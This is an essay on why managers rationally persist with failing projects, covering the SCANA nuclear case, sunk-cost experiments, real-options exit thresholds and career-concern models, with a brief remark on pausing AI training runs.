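# Why Managers Rationally Persist with Failing Projects, and What This Means for Halt Decisions at AI Firms

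## When persisting with a failing project is a mistake, and for whom

Escalation of commitment means continuing a course of action after bad news, when the expected gains no longer cover the remaining costs. Psychologists have studied it since the 1970s, mostly as an error of judgement. Economists have offered another interpretation, in which keeping a failing project alive is a good choice for the manager but someone else bears the loss. The difference matters to anyone designing a process for deciding when to stop a project, whether it is a power station or the training of an AI model.

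In 2008 SCANA, a South Carolina utility, agreed with a state-owned partner, Santee Cooper, to build two nuclear reactors at its V.C. Summer plant. SCANA's share of the estimated cost, $5.4 billion, exceeded the company's market value. The plan relied on $1.4 billion in federal tax credits, which SCANA could claim in full only if both reactors were producing power by 1 January 2021. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Complaint* (2020) alleges that senior managers knew the project was not viable without the credits.

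On 21 April 2015 SCANA's chief executive, Kevin Marsh, wrote in his notes of a meeting that the "current pace won't achieve 2020". A week later SCANA's nuclear team wrote in a memorandum that workers had completed less than 8% of the direct construction work in two years and would have to complete 84% in the next four and a half, which meant working more than four and a half times as fast. In October the engineering firm Bechtel, which SCANA had hired to review the schedule, told Marsh that even in the best case the second reactor would not be ready before June 2022. Work continued, and Marsh and his head of nuclear operations, Stephen Byrne, kept giving regulators and investors the old dates. SCANA had spent $9 billion by the time it abandoned both reactors in July 2017, when they were less than half built.

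Those are a regulator's allegations, but Marsh later pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit mail and wire fraud, and a judge sentenced him to two years in prison. According to the Justice Department's *Former SCANA CEO Sentenced to Two Years for Defrauding Ratepayers* (2021), he and others withheld bad news from regulators in late 2016 "in an effort to keep the project going".

SCANA's customers were helping to pay for the project, so folly doesn't fully explain the decision to continue. State law let the company raise their rates to cover the cost of capital during construction, and they paid over $1 billion more as a result. Marsh's bonuses depended in part on his oversight of the project. The same law let regulators disallow the higher rates if they judged that SCANA had managed the work imprudently, so the company risked losing revenue by being candid about the schedule.

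### Sunk costs and the one-third threshold

A sunk cost is money, time or effort already spent that cannot be recovered. A project's continuation value is the expected future gains from continuing it minus the expected future costs, ignoring sunk costs. If stopping brings in nothing and costs nothing, an owner should continue when the continuation value is positive and stop when it is negative.

Suppose that finishing a project costs 10 million, and that the finished project pays 30 million with probability *p* and nothing otherwise. In millions, the continuation value is

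30*p* − 10,

which is zero at *p* = 1/3. Below one chance in three the firm should stop. To see why past spending drops out, call it *S*. Finishing leaves the firm with 30*p* − 10 − *S* on average and stopping leaves it with −*S*, so the gap between the two is 30*p* − 10 whatever *S* may be. A firm that has sunk 40 and faces even odds should finish, because an average final loss of 35 beats a certain loss of 40. A firm that has sunk only 1 and faces odds of one in five should stop, because finishing would turn a loss of 1 into an average loss of 5.

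Past spending can still matter under this rule. It often lowers the remaining cost. A project that costs 25 and succeeds half the time, for an expected payoff of 15, is not worth starting (15 − 25 = −10), but once 15 has been spent it is worth finishing (15 − 10 = 5). Past spending can also be evidence about *p*. *Mnemonomics*, an economic theory of sunk cost bias, starts from an investor who no longer remembers his original forecast. He can infer something about how promising the project once looked from how much he spent on it, so he is right to take that spending into account. In both cases, past spending matters only because it changes the remaining cost or the estimated odds.

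In most large firms, the person who runs a project does not own it. Economists call the party for whom someone decides the principal, such as the owners or a board acting for them. The agent is the party who makes the decision or supplies the information for it, here the manager. The first best is the decision that would maximise the project's value to the principal if it used everything the agent knows. If a board believes *p* is 1/2 but the manager knows it is 1/5, the board would finish the project, even though the first best is to stop.

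The V.C. Summer nuclear project shows that even identifying the principal can be hard. Shareholders wanted a return, while customers wanted cheap power and were paying much of the financing costs. Another month of construction could therefore be tolerable for shareholders but a clear loss for customers.

### Three senses of "mistake"

People who say that a manager was wrong to persist may mean that the project lost money. This is the easiest charge to prove and the least informative. At *p* = 1/2 the firm in the example ought to finish, although half the time it will lose its 10 million. At *p* = 1/5 it ought to stop, but a manager who finishes anyway will collect 30 million one time in five and appear to have been right. A list of famous failures is therefore little evidence of how often managers persist wrongly, since it includes good bets that failed and omits bad bets that succeeded.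 Barry Staw, the psychologist who began the research on escalation, raised this problem himself. Tahmisoglu and Ganzetti summarise the main question of his 1981 article, *The Escalation of Commitment to a Course of Action*, as whether commitment leads people into error or observers merely apply that label to decisions that turned out badly.

A second meaning is that continuing had a negative continuation value given what was known at the time. The definition of escalation uses this sense, which is harder to establish. Marsh's note of April 2015 was about the pace at the time, which could still have picked up. Bechtel's findings that October gave much less reason for hope, although its best case still had the first reactor ready in December 2020, just inside the deadline. The answer also depends on whose knowledge counts. An investor who bought SCANA's bonds in June 2016 on the basis of the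 published schedule may have judged soundly on the facts he had, even though the managers had facts that pointed the other way.

Calling persistence a mistake may also mean that it was bad for the person who decided. In hindsight it was bad for Marsh, who went to prison and forfeited $5 million. Whether it was a poor bet for him in 2015 depends on what he stood to lose by stopping then and on how likely he thought a recovery, or exposure, to be. The economic models are about managers who expect to gain by going on when the firm can expect to lose.

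### The psychological explanation

The rival view is that the manager is also mistaken by his own standards. Staw (1976), in *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, asked business students to play an executive who gives $10 million to one of two product lines, sees how both fare over five years, and then divides another $20 million between them. Students who had made the first choice themselves gave more to a failing line than students who had inherited it. Staw attributed this to self-justification, in which people keep funding a bad choice to avoid admitting that it was bad. Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, defined the "sunk cost effect" as a greater tendency to continue something after investing money, effort or time in it. They told students that a rival had just brought out a better aeroplane than the one their company was developing. Of 48 students whose project was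 90% complete, 41 would spend the last of the budget to finish it, but of 60 who had spent nothing, only 10 would put in a million dollars to begin. Arkes and Blumer drew part of their explanation from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose under risk. Someone already deep in losses feels a further loss only slightly and a comparable gain keenly, and finds a certain loss especially hard to accept, so he gambles on recovery. Arkes and Blumer thought the underlying motive was a wish not to appear wasteful.

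The aeroplane result is large, but the two stories differ in more than the money already spent. A million dollars buys a ten-million-dollar aeroplane in the first story and a one-million-dollar aeroplane in the second. When Arkes and Blumer made the second a ten-million-dollar aeroplane too, they also multiplied the remaining cost by ten. Their field experiment avoids this problem. They sold season tickets for a university theatre at randomly assigned prices, and over the first five plays buyers who had paid full price used 4.11 tickets on average, compared with about 3.3 for those who got a discount. However, each group had fewer than twenty people, and the difference was no longer significant in the second half of the season.

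Staw's finding has replicated less consistently. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, ran his scenario with 365 Polish speakers, who gave more to whichever product was doing well, regardless of who had chosen it. They also cite work by Negrini, Riedl and Wibral, whose participants honoured sunk costs in hypothetical stories but did the reverse in a behavioural task. Martens and Orzen (2021), in *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action*, used the methods of experimental economics and found that people react differently to bad news when it comes with a financial loss and they made the original investment. A preregistered study, *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), found partial support for Staw. The bias seems to exist, then, but it depends on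 the experimental set-up, and it would be rash to assume that it explains most of what executives do with real budgets. Arkes and Blumer opened with two US senators defending a half-built waterway because of what it had already cost, but conceded in a footnote that the senators may have had other motives.

### Four rational explanations

McAfee, Mialon and Mialon (2010) argue in *Do Sunk Costs Matter?* that it is rational in many situations to let sunk costs affect a decision, because of the information they carry, reputation, or limits on money and time. The economic literature on failing projects has settled on slightly different motives: option value, reputation, private stakes and hidden information. These motives affect the example in different ways.

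Option value lowers the firm's own threshold. The figure of 1/3 assumes that the firm chooses once between paying the whole 10 million and walking away. Suppose the firm can first spend 1 million on a test that settles whether the project will work, and pay the 10 million only if it will. Continuing is then worth 20*p* − 1, which is positive whenever *p* is above 1/20. A project with a one in five chance of working, worth −4 as an all-or-nothing bet, is worth 3 with the test. Real tests are less conclusive, so they lower the threshold by less. An owner who ran the project herself would make the same choice, so persisting for this reason is not a mistake in the second sense, even if the project fails.

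Concern for reputation lowers the manager's threshold for continuing, while the firm's stays at 1/3. Others can see when a project is abandoned, and they draw conclusions about whoever picked it. A manager who cares about the firm's money but counts the damage to his reputation as a loss of 4 will continue until *p* falls to 1/5. Between 1/5 and 1/3, he is acting sensibly for himself but at the owners' expense. The philosopher Ryan Doody argues that something close to this is generally reasonable, because people want others to see them as desirable teammates and a visible reversal may expose a shortcoming.

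Some evidence suggests that the reward is real. In *Staying the Course*, Dorison, Umphres and Lerner (2021) described to American adults a person who had either finished a product that a competitor had already bettered or abandoned it to cut the losses. In a game played for money, participants entrusted 29% more to the person who had persisted. Two other results fit the economic explanation less well. Persistence clearly raised ratings of integrity and benevolence but only slightly raised ratings of ability, whereas economists' models of reputation are mainly about ability. And people who knew that others would see their choice persisted no more often than people who chose in private, which is odd if they persisted to impress others. Dorison and colleagues suggest that people may have absorbed the audience's standards long before making the choice.

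Private stakes also shift the manager's threshold for continuing, and can remove it entirely. A project brings its manager pay, staff and standing for as long as it lasts. Suppose he receives a tenth of the project's profit or loss, which looks like a sound incentive, and running the project is worth 1 million to him in other ways. His gain from continuing is then 3*p* − 1 + 1, or 3*p*, which is positive whenever success is possible. He would continue even with a 1% chance of success, where the continuation value is −9.7 million.

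Hidden information affects what the board knows about the project without changing either threshold. If the manager knows that *p* is 1/5 but the board believes it is 1/2, the board approves a project that it values at 5 and he values at −4. This does little harm by itself, because a manager who wanted what the board wants would report the true figure. It does harm when he also has a reputation or a bonus to protect, because he then gains by staying silent.

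Outsiders may be uninformed about a failing project even when the board is not. On 26 July 2016, the SEC alleges, Byrne told SCANA's directors that the project was missing most of its milestones. Two days later he told analysts that he saw nothing that would change the completion dates. The directors had heard enough to ask hard questions a year before the project ended, but the regulators who approved the customers' rates and the investors who held the company's bonds had not.

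## The value of waiting before giving up

A firm can be right to run a business at a loss even when its managers want exactly what its owners want and hide nothing from them. It is enough that stopping is expensive to undo and that revenue may recover. If the owner of a copper mine shuts it, she loses the crew and the tunnels flood, and she must pay to start again if the price of copper doubles the next year. The losses she takes by staying open buy her a real option, which is the right, but not the obligation, to act on a real project later, when she knows more.

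### The exit threshold

*Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty* (Dixit 1989) works out how large a loss a firm should bear before leaving a market, if it can pay to come back. A simpler case, using the methods of Dixit and Pindyck's 1994 textbook *Investment under Uncertainty*, is a firm that can't come back. It earns revenue of *X* a year and costs *c* a year to run. Leaving costs nothing and brings in nothing. Revenue follows a geometric Brownian motion, which means that its percentage changes are random and independent of past changes. These changes average *a* a year (the drift), and their standard deviation over a year is roughly *s* (the volatility). The owner discounts future money at a rate *r*, which must be higher than *a*.

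Let *V* be the value of the running business when revenue is *X*. Owning it must bring the same return as any other use of the money, so

*rV* = *X* − *c* + *aXV*′ + ½*s*²*X*²*V*″.

The left side is the return the owner requires. On the right are the current profit and the expected change in the value of the business, part of it from drift and part from volatility. Volatility adds value because the owner can quit: she gains more from a rise in revenue than she loses from an equal fall. The solution is

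*V* = *X*/(*r* − *a*) − *c*/*r* + *AX*ᵇ.

The first two terms are the value of a business that has to run for ever, and the last is the value of being allowed to quit. That right is worth most when revenue is low and almost nothing when revenue is high, so the exponent *b* must be negative. Putting the last term back into the equation shows that *b* is the negative root of

½*s*²*b*(*b* − 1) + *ab* − *r* = 0.

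Two conditions settle the constant *A* and the exit threshold *X*∗, the revenue at which stopping becomes better than going on. At *X*∗ the business must be worth zero, since that is what quitting brings. The slope *V*′ must also be zero there, because otherwise the owner could do better by quitting slightly earlier or later. Together they give

*X*∗ = [*b*/(*b* − 1)] × (*r* − *a*)*c*/*r*.

The second factor, (*r* − *a*)*c*/*r*, is the break-even revenue for an owner who must choose today between quitting and running the business for ever. With no drift, it equals *c*. The first factor lies between 0 and 1 and lowers the threshold because the owner can also quit later. As volatility falls towards zero, this factor approaches 1 if the drift is zero or positive, so it no longer lowers the threshold. If revenue is shrinking, the factor stays below 1 and the threshold approaches the running cost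 *c*, because an owner who can foresee the decline does best to collect the remaining profits and quit when they run out.

At a discount rate of 5% and with no drift, a volatility of 0.2 makes *b* about −1.16, and the firm should leave when revenue falls to 54% of running cost. At a volatility of 0.4, *b* is about −0.44 and the threshold is 30%. The table gives the threshold for other cases at the same discount rate, as a percentage of running cost.

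| Drift in revenue | *s* = 0.1 | *s* = 0.2 | *s* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling 2% a year | 85% | 65% | 39% |
| Flat | 73% | 54% | 30% |
| Growing 2% a year | 50% | 37% | 20% |

Even in a market that shrinks by 2% a year, the owner should tolerate sizeable losses if revenue is volatile enough. A higher discount rate makes her less patient. With no drift and a volatility of 0.2, raising the rate to 10% raises the threshold from 54% to 64%. If closing down costs *E*, the threshold falls as if the running cost were lower by *rE*, the yearly interest on *E*.

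Suppose a business costs 100 million a year to run and brings in 80 million, and its revenue has no drift and a volatility of 0.2. If it could never close, it would be worth −400 million. The right to quit is worth about 584 million, so the business is worth about 184 million even though it loses 20 million a year. There is about a 57% chance that its revenue will get back to 100 million before falling to the exit threshold. The other 43% of such businesses will lose money every year until they close, and their owners will have made no mistake. A long run of losses isn't evidence of a mistake either, because the exit threshold is a level of revenue, and revenue can stay between that level and 100 million for years.

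The formula is sensitive to volatility, which nobody can observe directly. A manager who persuades a board that volatility is 0.4 rather than 0.2 lowers the threshold from 54 million to 30 million without any change in the business. The model also assumes that the owner can finance losses indefinitely and knows the drift.

### Leaving and coming back

If the firm could close and reopen for free, it would have no reason to bear a loss, so it would close whenever revenue fell below running cost and reopen when revenue recovered. Dixit's full model has one trigger for leaving and another for entering, and the gap between them grows quickly with the cost of entering or leaving. I solved his equations for a discount rate of 5%, no drift, a volatility of 0.2 and free exit. If entry costs as much as one year's operation, the firm leaves when revenue falls to about 76% of running cost and returns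 when it reaches about 142%. If entry costs only a tenth as much, the triggers are still 87% and 116%. When revenue is between the triggers, the firm stays as it was, whether open or closed. Economists call this hysteresis, an effect that outlasts its cause.

Dixit (1992) observed in *Investment and Hysteresis* that firms absorb operating losses for long periods, and that the price can fall well below average variable cost without driving them out. Stubborn managers would also produce long periods of loss, so a better test is whether persistence varies with the factors that make waiting valuable. O'Brien and Folta (2009) found in *Sunk costs, uncertainty and market exit* that uncertainty deters firms from leaving an industry only where the sunk costs of entering and leaving it are sizeable. They also found that these costs depend on how technology-intensive the industry is, how far the firm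 competes on innovation and how it has diversified.

That combination is hard to explain by psychology alone. A manager who can't bear to waste past spending should persist where sunk costs are high, whether or not the market is uncertain. But the result shows only the direction of the effect, not whether firms exit at the right level of revenue. Managers who stay well past the threshold for their own reasons could produce a similar pattern, since an uncertain market also gives them better excuses.

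Research projects can reverse the prediction that the value of waiting makes firms persist. Weeds's *'Reverse Hysteresis'* (1999) models a firm whose research may fail and whose profit from a discovery would vary over time. Such a firm may abandon research while it still expects a profit. Each month of research is a new investment, and if the firm can resume the work later, it may do better to spend the money when a discovery would be worth more. The value of waiting therefore favours whichever course preserves more options, which usually means continuing to operate a mine but can mean stopping a research programme.

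### Paying to learn

The owner of a copper mine can follow the copper price whether her mine is open or shut, so she keeps a losing mine open only because reopening it is expensive. Some information, however, comes only from continuing a project. A firm has to keep testing a drug to learn whether it works, and this can justify persisting even if stopping and restarting are free.

Suppose a firm pays 10 million a year to look for a compound worth 50 million. If its approach is sound, success comes after two years on average, at a constant rate of 0.5 a year. If the approach is unsound, success never comes. Economists call this good-news learning: successes arrive as events, so silence is discouraging. When the firm believes with probability *p* that the approach is sound, a year's search brings in 0.5 × 50*p*, or 25*p* million, and costs 10 million. It should stop when *p* falls to

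*p*∗ = 10/25 = 0.4.

A firm that starts out 80% confident that its approach is sound has odds of four to one in favour. Each year without success cuts those odds by about 39%. After about 3.6 years they reach two to three, and the firm should stop, even though it should still see a 40% chance that the approach is sound. By then it has spent 36 million. The firm should have planned on the first day to persist this long without success, though an outsider might well call it escalation.

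Klein, Marlats and Menager (2026) find the same pattern in a race between rival innovators. Spending stays constant until the rivals' shared belief that the innovation is feasible reaches a threshold, then stops for good. If results take time to come in, however, periods of falling investment alternate with breaks, so a firm that has stopped spending has not necessarily given up.

In bad-news learning, failures arrive as events, and their absence is encouraging. Suppose a plant of a new design earns 10 million a year. If the design is flawed, breakdowns will occur every two years on average and cost 40 million each, so a flawed plant loses 10 million a year on average. The firm will close the plant after the first breakdown. At a discount rate of 5%, a sound plant is worth 200 million and a flawed one only about −18 million, because the firm doesn't keep it for long. Opening the plant is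 worthwhile if the chance that the design is sound is above 1/12. At a chance of one in five, the firm expects to lose money at a rate of 6 million a year at first, but the plant is still worth about 25 million. The firm accepts the expected early losses to find out whether the design is sound, and it becomes more confident with each year that passes without a breakdown.

### When past spending is evidence

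In both examples the firm's history changed its beliefs. McAfee and colleagues use this to defend paying attention to sunk costs. In a 2007 version of their paper, which Gwern Branwen's essay *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* quotes at length, they consider a project that will take an unknown amount of money to complete. Every million spent without completing it is evidence about how much more it will need. Whether to continue depends on the hazard, which is the chance that the next instalment completes the project, given that earlier ones did not.

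Suppose a finished project is worth 21 million and its total cost is equally likely to be 10, 20 or 30 million. The firm pays in instalments of 10 million. The chance that the next instalment completes the project is 1/3 at the start, 1/2 after one failure and 1 after two. Working backwards from the last instalment shows that the expected net value of continuing rises as the firm spends more, from 1 million at the start to 6 million after it has spent 10 million and 11 million after it has spent 20 million.

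The hazard can also fall. Suppose that half of all projects are hopeless and that each instalment of 10 million has an even chance of completing a project that isn't. The first instalment succeeds with probability 1/4. If it fails, the chance that the project is hopeless rises to 2/3, so the second succeeds with probability only 1/6. If the prize is 50 million, only the first instalment is worth funding. In this case, a firm that has already spent money should be less willing to continue. McAfee and colleagues conclude that past spending is irrelevant only when the hazard is exactly constant, which they consider a rather special case.

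They add two reasons to persist. A large loss suggests that returns are highly variable, which makes the option to continue more valuable. And someone with limited time left has fewer years to recover the cost of trying something new. *Mnemonomics* likewise allows past spending to count for or against continuing, because high past costs can also signal high future costs.

This defence works only if the past cost carries information, which it sometimes doesn't. Guenzel, a finance researcher at the Wharton School, studied mergers in which the buyer pays with a fixed number of its own shares. Movements in the whole stock market between the binding agreement and completion change the final price, but they shouldn't reveal much about the business being bought. Yet buyers were slower to sell when these movements had made them pay more. Moving from the lower to the upper quartile of these cost shocks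 cut later divestiture rates by 8–9%, and the effect was concentrated in years when the chief executive who had made the purchase was still in office. Neither learning from costs nor the value of waiting easily explains this pattern, which looks much more like the psychological sunk cost effect.

Firms can also learn badly because they pay too little attention to history. A project that promises 15 million and always seems to need 10 million more will pass every review, because the firm correctly ignores what it has already spent. After five overruns, the project has cost 50 million. Adner (2007), in *Real Options and Resource Reallocation Processes*, describes "rational escalation" in the presence of sunk costs. In this example, the firm can avoid such escalation by treating each overrun as evidence that the next estimate is too low.

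### Options that never expire

All of these calculations assume that the firm will stop when it reaches the threshold. In the example of the business with revenue of 80 million, the right to quit was worth 584 million. If the firm never uses that right, the business is worth −400 million rather than the calculated 184 million.

Adner and Levinthal (2004), in *What Is Not a Real Option*, argue that this is a common danger. The buyer of a financial option can't improve the underlying share, can see its price at any time, and knows when the option expires. A team developing a new technology can change what its project is worth, has no market price to check, and can't know in advance if or when competition will close the opportunity. Most importantly, the team can change its target. A product that fails with hospitals may sell to vets, and a team that misses a technical milestone this year may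 reach it next year with another approach. A trial can show that an idea works, but no number of failed trials can show that it wouldn't work with more money or in another market. Adner and Levinthal call this the "impossibility of proving failure".

Adner and Levinthal don't think everyone in a firm will be ready to give up on a project at the same time. For an executive with twenty projects, dropping one is a small matter. The people who work on it know less about the alternatives and have careers at stake, so they will see promise in it for longer. Managers at one high-technology firm told Adner and Levinthal about a "death row" of projects that the company had formally agreed to end but repeatedly let continue.

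Adner and Levinthal conclude that to stay flexible about stopping a project, a firm must be rigid about everything else. It should fix the target market, the technical approach and the deadline before it starts. They admit that a project that fails at its first aim often produces something else of value, which a strict rule will discard. So they consider option reasoning better suited to overseas factories and licences than to open-ended technology development. Their argument also implies that firms that actually manage projects as options should abandon more of them, and sooner.

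Adner and Levinthal say most projects lack a deadline set by others. The V.C. Summer reactors had one, yet work continued for 21 months after Bechtel warned that the second reactor would be late. Such a deadline does little to stop a failing project if the people who know the project will miss it can keep quiet.

The journal printed several replies with the article. In one, *Real Options as Engines of Choice and Heterogeneity*, McGrath, Ferrier and Mendelow object that abandonment is only one form of flexibility. A firm may also change a project's scale or design it for a different later use. A project whose aims can shift gives the firm more future choices, so it ought to have more option value. The three also argue that criteria fixed at the outset reflect only what the firm knew then. If the results surprise the firm, some of the assumptions behind those criteria were wrong, and it would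 be odd to keep following the criteria.

McGrath and colleagues give the example of a team that planned a large, irreversible investment in Bluetooth services for public places, assuming that millions of devices would be in use within three years. After discussions with McGrath, the team planned instead to sell to a few small markets first and to test as many assumptions as possible for little money. The company later folded the work into an existing business and closed the separate venture. McGrath and colleagues say the change of direction was easier because the firm had committed less. They blame famous flops such as the Iridium project on a failure to apply option reasoning with discipline. They also list other ways to make stopping easier, including public spending limits and making different people responsible for starting a project and for evaluating it.

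In *Do Real Options Lead to Escalation of Commitment?* (2004), Asghar Zardkoohi argues that escalation occurs mainly in organisations other than unregulated, profit-seeking firms, and that the best policy needs flexible timing when returns are volatile. SCANA fits his first claim fairly well, since it was a regulated utility whose customers were paying for construction. In *Real options pricing and organizations* (2004), Kogut and Kulatilaka expect organisations to develop rules of thumb against biases such as escalation, because those that ignore optionlike investments will suffer for it.

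In their rejoinder, *Real options and real tradeoffs*, Adner and Levinthal (2004) complain that the replies treat a strategic trade-off as a problem of implementation. They distinguish spending that buys access to a known list of follow-on investments from an experiment that keeps generating new ones. This seems right, and the replies do not remove the difficulty. McGrath and colleagues show that changing the target can be wise. But a manager who has learned something and a manager who wants to keep his job will both ask to change it, and option theory gives a board no way to tell them apart. Fixed criteria will end some good projects. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on how often late changes of target succeed, which none of the participants measured.

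Managers acting in good faith can still misjudge an option's value. *Toward a behavioral theory of real options* points out that firms have limited information about the current value of real assets, so managers may wrongly keep or drop an option.

### When going on is the irreversible choice

The plant of uncertain design was worth opening with only a one in twelve chance of being sound, because the firm could pay for one breakdown and then abandon the plant. If a breakdown cost 800 million instead of 40 million, the chance would have to be 78% by the same calculation. Learning from failures is a sensible policy only if the firm, and everyone else, can bear the first failure.

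Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, in a 1974 article on environmental preservation, and Claude Henry, in a paper from the same year, studied decisions where going ahead does permanent damage. Suppose a government can dam a valley. There is an 80% chance that the dam will bring a net gain of 10 million, and a 20% chance that the valley will turn out to be so valuable that the dam causes a net loss of 30 million. Building now is worth 8 − 6 = 2 million on average, so a government that had to decide now and cared only about the average would build. If a survey will settle the question within a year, however, the government can wait and build only in the good case. At a discount rate of 5%, waiting is worth 0.8 × 10/1.05, or about 7.6 million, which is 5.6 million more than building now, even for a government that is indifferent to risk.

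Irreversibility produces this result. If the government could remove the dam after an unfavourable survey, at a total cost of 1 million, building at once would be worth 7.8 million, slightly more than waiting. Arrow and Fisher argued that irreversible development must meet a stricter test than having a positive expected benefit, and Henry showed that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages will choose the irreversible course too often. Robert Pindyck similarly argues in *Sunk Costs and Real Options in Antitrust* that a firm making an ordinary investment gives up the option to wait for news, and that this loss is as real a cost as the price of the machine it buys.

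The argument for stopping holds only if the news can arrive while the project is at a standstill. If the government could learn the valley's value only by building the dam, waiting would bring it nothing and building would still be worth 2 million. Waiting must also be cheap enough. In the example, the government should be willing to give up at most 5.6 million for the survey.

When continuing and stopping are both hard to undo, the option value of each has to be weighed against the other. Closing a mine gives up the chance of a recovery, but keeping it open may poison a river. An owner who considers only the lost chance of recovery will keep the mine open too long. Pausing the training of an AI model may be easy to reverse if the developer keeps a saved copy. When a halt is easy to reverse, continuing has little option value, and even a modest chance of permanent harm can be enough to justify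 stopping.

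## How quitting reveals a bad choice

The owner of a losing copper mine keeps it open because the price may recover, but a bank manager may keep lending to a borrower who has stopped paying without any such hope. If he lends the borrower enough to cover the interest, the loan will look sound to outsiders. A bank that cared only about profit would refuse. Rajan (1994), in *Why Bank Credit Policies Fluctuate*, explains that managers do this because they care about how they look now, and admitting to a bad loan makes them look like poor judges of borrowers. The admission hurts their reputation most in good times, when the market expects loans to be sound. Rajan found that the New England banking crisis of the early 1990s was consistent with this account.

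Economists call this motive a career concern. A manager cares what others infer about his ability because his future pay or position depends on it.

### Visible acts and hidden results

Career concerns can be good for a firm. In Bengt Holmström's model in *Managerial Incentive Problems* (1999), employers see what a manager produces but not how hard he works. Good results make him look able, so he works hard even without a bonus. Employers expect this effort and allow for it when they judge his ability, so a manager who slacked off would look less able than he is. *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"* (Heinsalu, 2018) corrected errors in the mathematics and found that the results stayed qualitatively the same.

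Investors and possible employers can often see that a manager is still running a project, but not how it is going. The manager usually learns that it is failing before his superiors do. Kanodia, Bushman and Dickhaut pointed out in 1989 that if he then drops the project, he reveals what he has learned, and therefore that he chose badly in the first place.

*Escalation of Commitment and CEO Departures* (Chulkov and Barron, 2021) uses the same setting. An executive chooses between two projects, only one of which will suit conditions he can't yet observe. A "smart" executive chooses correctly more than half the time, and a "dumb" one half the time. Nobody, including the executive, knows which type he is. He then learns privately whether he chose correctly. The firm wants him to drop a wrong choice, but it sees only whether he continues.

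Suppose that half of all executives are smart, and that smart ones choose correctly 70% of the time and dumb ones 50%. If everyone who has chosen wrongly stops, then out of 100 smart and 100 dumb executives, 30 smart and 50 dumb ones will stop, so an executive who stops has a 37.5% chance of being smart. The other 70 smart and 50 dumb executives will continue, so one who continues has a 58% chance. Stopping therefore leaves an executive's reputation about 21 percentage points lower than continuing would.

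That gap tempts some executives to continue with projects they know are bad. If half of those with bad projects do so, the chance that an executive who continues is smart falls to 53%, while the chance for one who stops is still 37.5%. Even if nearly everyone with a bad project continued, continuing would leave an executive's reputation at about 50%, where it began, so it would still look better than stopping. Economists say that able and less able agents pool when they act alike, so that the act reveals nothing about ability, and separate when their actions reveal who is who. Executives who hide a bad choice are trying to pool with those who made a good one.

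*Why Hang on to Losers* (Boot, 1992) applies this reasoning to companies that own several businesses. Everyone can see what a manager buys and sells, but only the manager receives early signs of how those investments will turn out. Boot shows that managers who care about their reputations will sell too few businesses. Small divisions should be the easiest to sell, since a small mistake does less harm to a manager's reputation.

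When managers keep businesses they should sell, an outsider has a reason to buy the whole company and sell those businesses. However, Boot finds that the threat of such a takeover is credible only when the company's assets are moderately specialised, not when they are very specialised or hardly specialised at all.

### The manager's threshold

The effect on a single decision depends on how much of the firm's money is the manager's own. Return to the project that costs 10 million to finish and pays 30 million with probability *p*. The firm should finish it if *p* is above 1/3. Suppose the manager receives 1% of the profit or bears 1% of the loss, and that stopping would cost him 0.05 million in future pay, because others would conclude that he had chosen badly. If finishing never harms his reputation, he will go on when

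0.01 × (30*p* − 10) > −0.05,

which means when *p* exceeds 1/6. At that threshold the project's continuation value is −5 million. The manager is risking 5 million of the firm's money to protect 50,000 of his own, and he is right to do so by his own lights, since he bears only a hundredth of the loss.

A larger share of the profit makes the manager more careful. With a 10% share, his threshold for continuing the project would be about 0.32, close to the firm's. With a 0.5% share, he would continue however poor the odds.

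The calculation assumes that nobody will ever connect him with a failure if he finishes the project. Suppose instead that a finished project which fails costs him the same 0.05 million. Stopping then costs him 0.05 for certain, and finishing costs him 0.05 with probability 1 − *p*. He goes on when

0.01 × (30*p* − 10) − 0.05 × (1 − *p*) > −0.05,

which means when *p* exceeds 2/7. Delay now buys him only a chance of vindication, which is small when the project is poor. The continuation value at his threshold is about −1.4 million, so the most that the firm can expect to lose has fallen by more than two thirds.

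If the later failure cost him 0.075 million, 1.5 times the cost of an early stop, his threshold would be exactly 1/3. If it cost him 0.1 million, his threshold would be 3/8, and he would abandon some projects that the firm ought to finish. Punishing late failure more than early stopping can therefore remove the distortion or reverse it, depending on the amounts.

A manager may also expect to have left by the time the failure comes to light. If he has an even chance of escaping the blame, his threshold falls from 2/7 to 3/13, and if he is sure to escape, it falls back to 1/6. In Chulkov and Barron's model, other employers can't distinguish an executive who leaves before the result is public from people who leave for ordinary reasons, such as illness. He also avoids any penalty that his old firm would have imposed. Leaving still hurts his reputation, because executives who leave to hide a failure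 lower the reputation of everyone who leaves.

### Bad news that only the manager sees

These thresholds treat the damage to the manager's reputation as fixed. In practice, it depends on the market's opinion of the project just before he stopped it, which in turn depends on how the market expects managers to behave. Halac and Kremer (2020), in *Experimenting with Career Concerns*, work out that opinion and those expectations together over time.

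A manager runs a project that is either good or bad. At the start, everyone, including the manager, believes it is good with probability *μ*₀. While the project runs, it earns a steady income of *x* per unit of time. A good project never fails, while a bad one fails at random, at an average rate of *λ* per unit of time, and each failure costs 1. Since *λ* is larger than *x*, a bad project loses money on average. The manager sees the failures, but the market sees only whether he is still running the project. He can stop at any time, and he discounts the future at a rate *r*. He values the project's profits and also receives, at every moment, *R* times the probability the market assigns to the project being good.

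This is bad-news learning. If the project has run until time *t* without failing, the manager's belief that it is good has risen to

*μ*(*t*) = *μ*₀ / [*μ*₀ + (1 − *μ*₀)e^(−*λt*)].

Put more simply, the odds that the project is good grow at a constant rate *λ*. One failure proves that it is bad. Halac and Kremer assume that the project is worth running at the outset, so the first best is to start it, to carry on for as long as it doesn't fail, and to stop at the first failure. The expected value of doing so is

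*μ*₀*x*/*r* + (1 − *μ*₀)(*x* − *λ*)/(*r* + *λ*).

The first term comes from good projects, which run for ever. The second comes from bad ones, which lose money until their first failure.

A manager with a career concern also continues his project for as long as it doesn't fail. The project was worth running at the start, and a period without failures makes him think better of it, so he would stop only if stopping improved his reputation. But a manager whose project has failed gains less from continuing, so he would already have stopped by the time a manager without a failure was willing to. Those still running their projects would then look at least as good as those who had quit, so quitting couldn't improve anyone's reputation.

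It follows that stopping proves failure. The market's belief drops to zero and stays there, whether the manager stops early or late.

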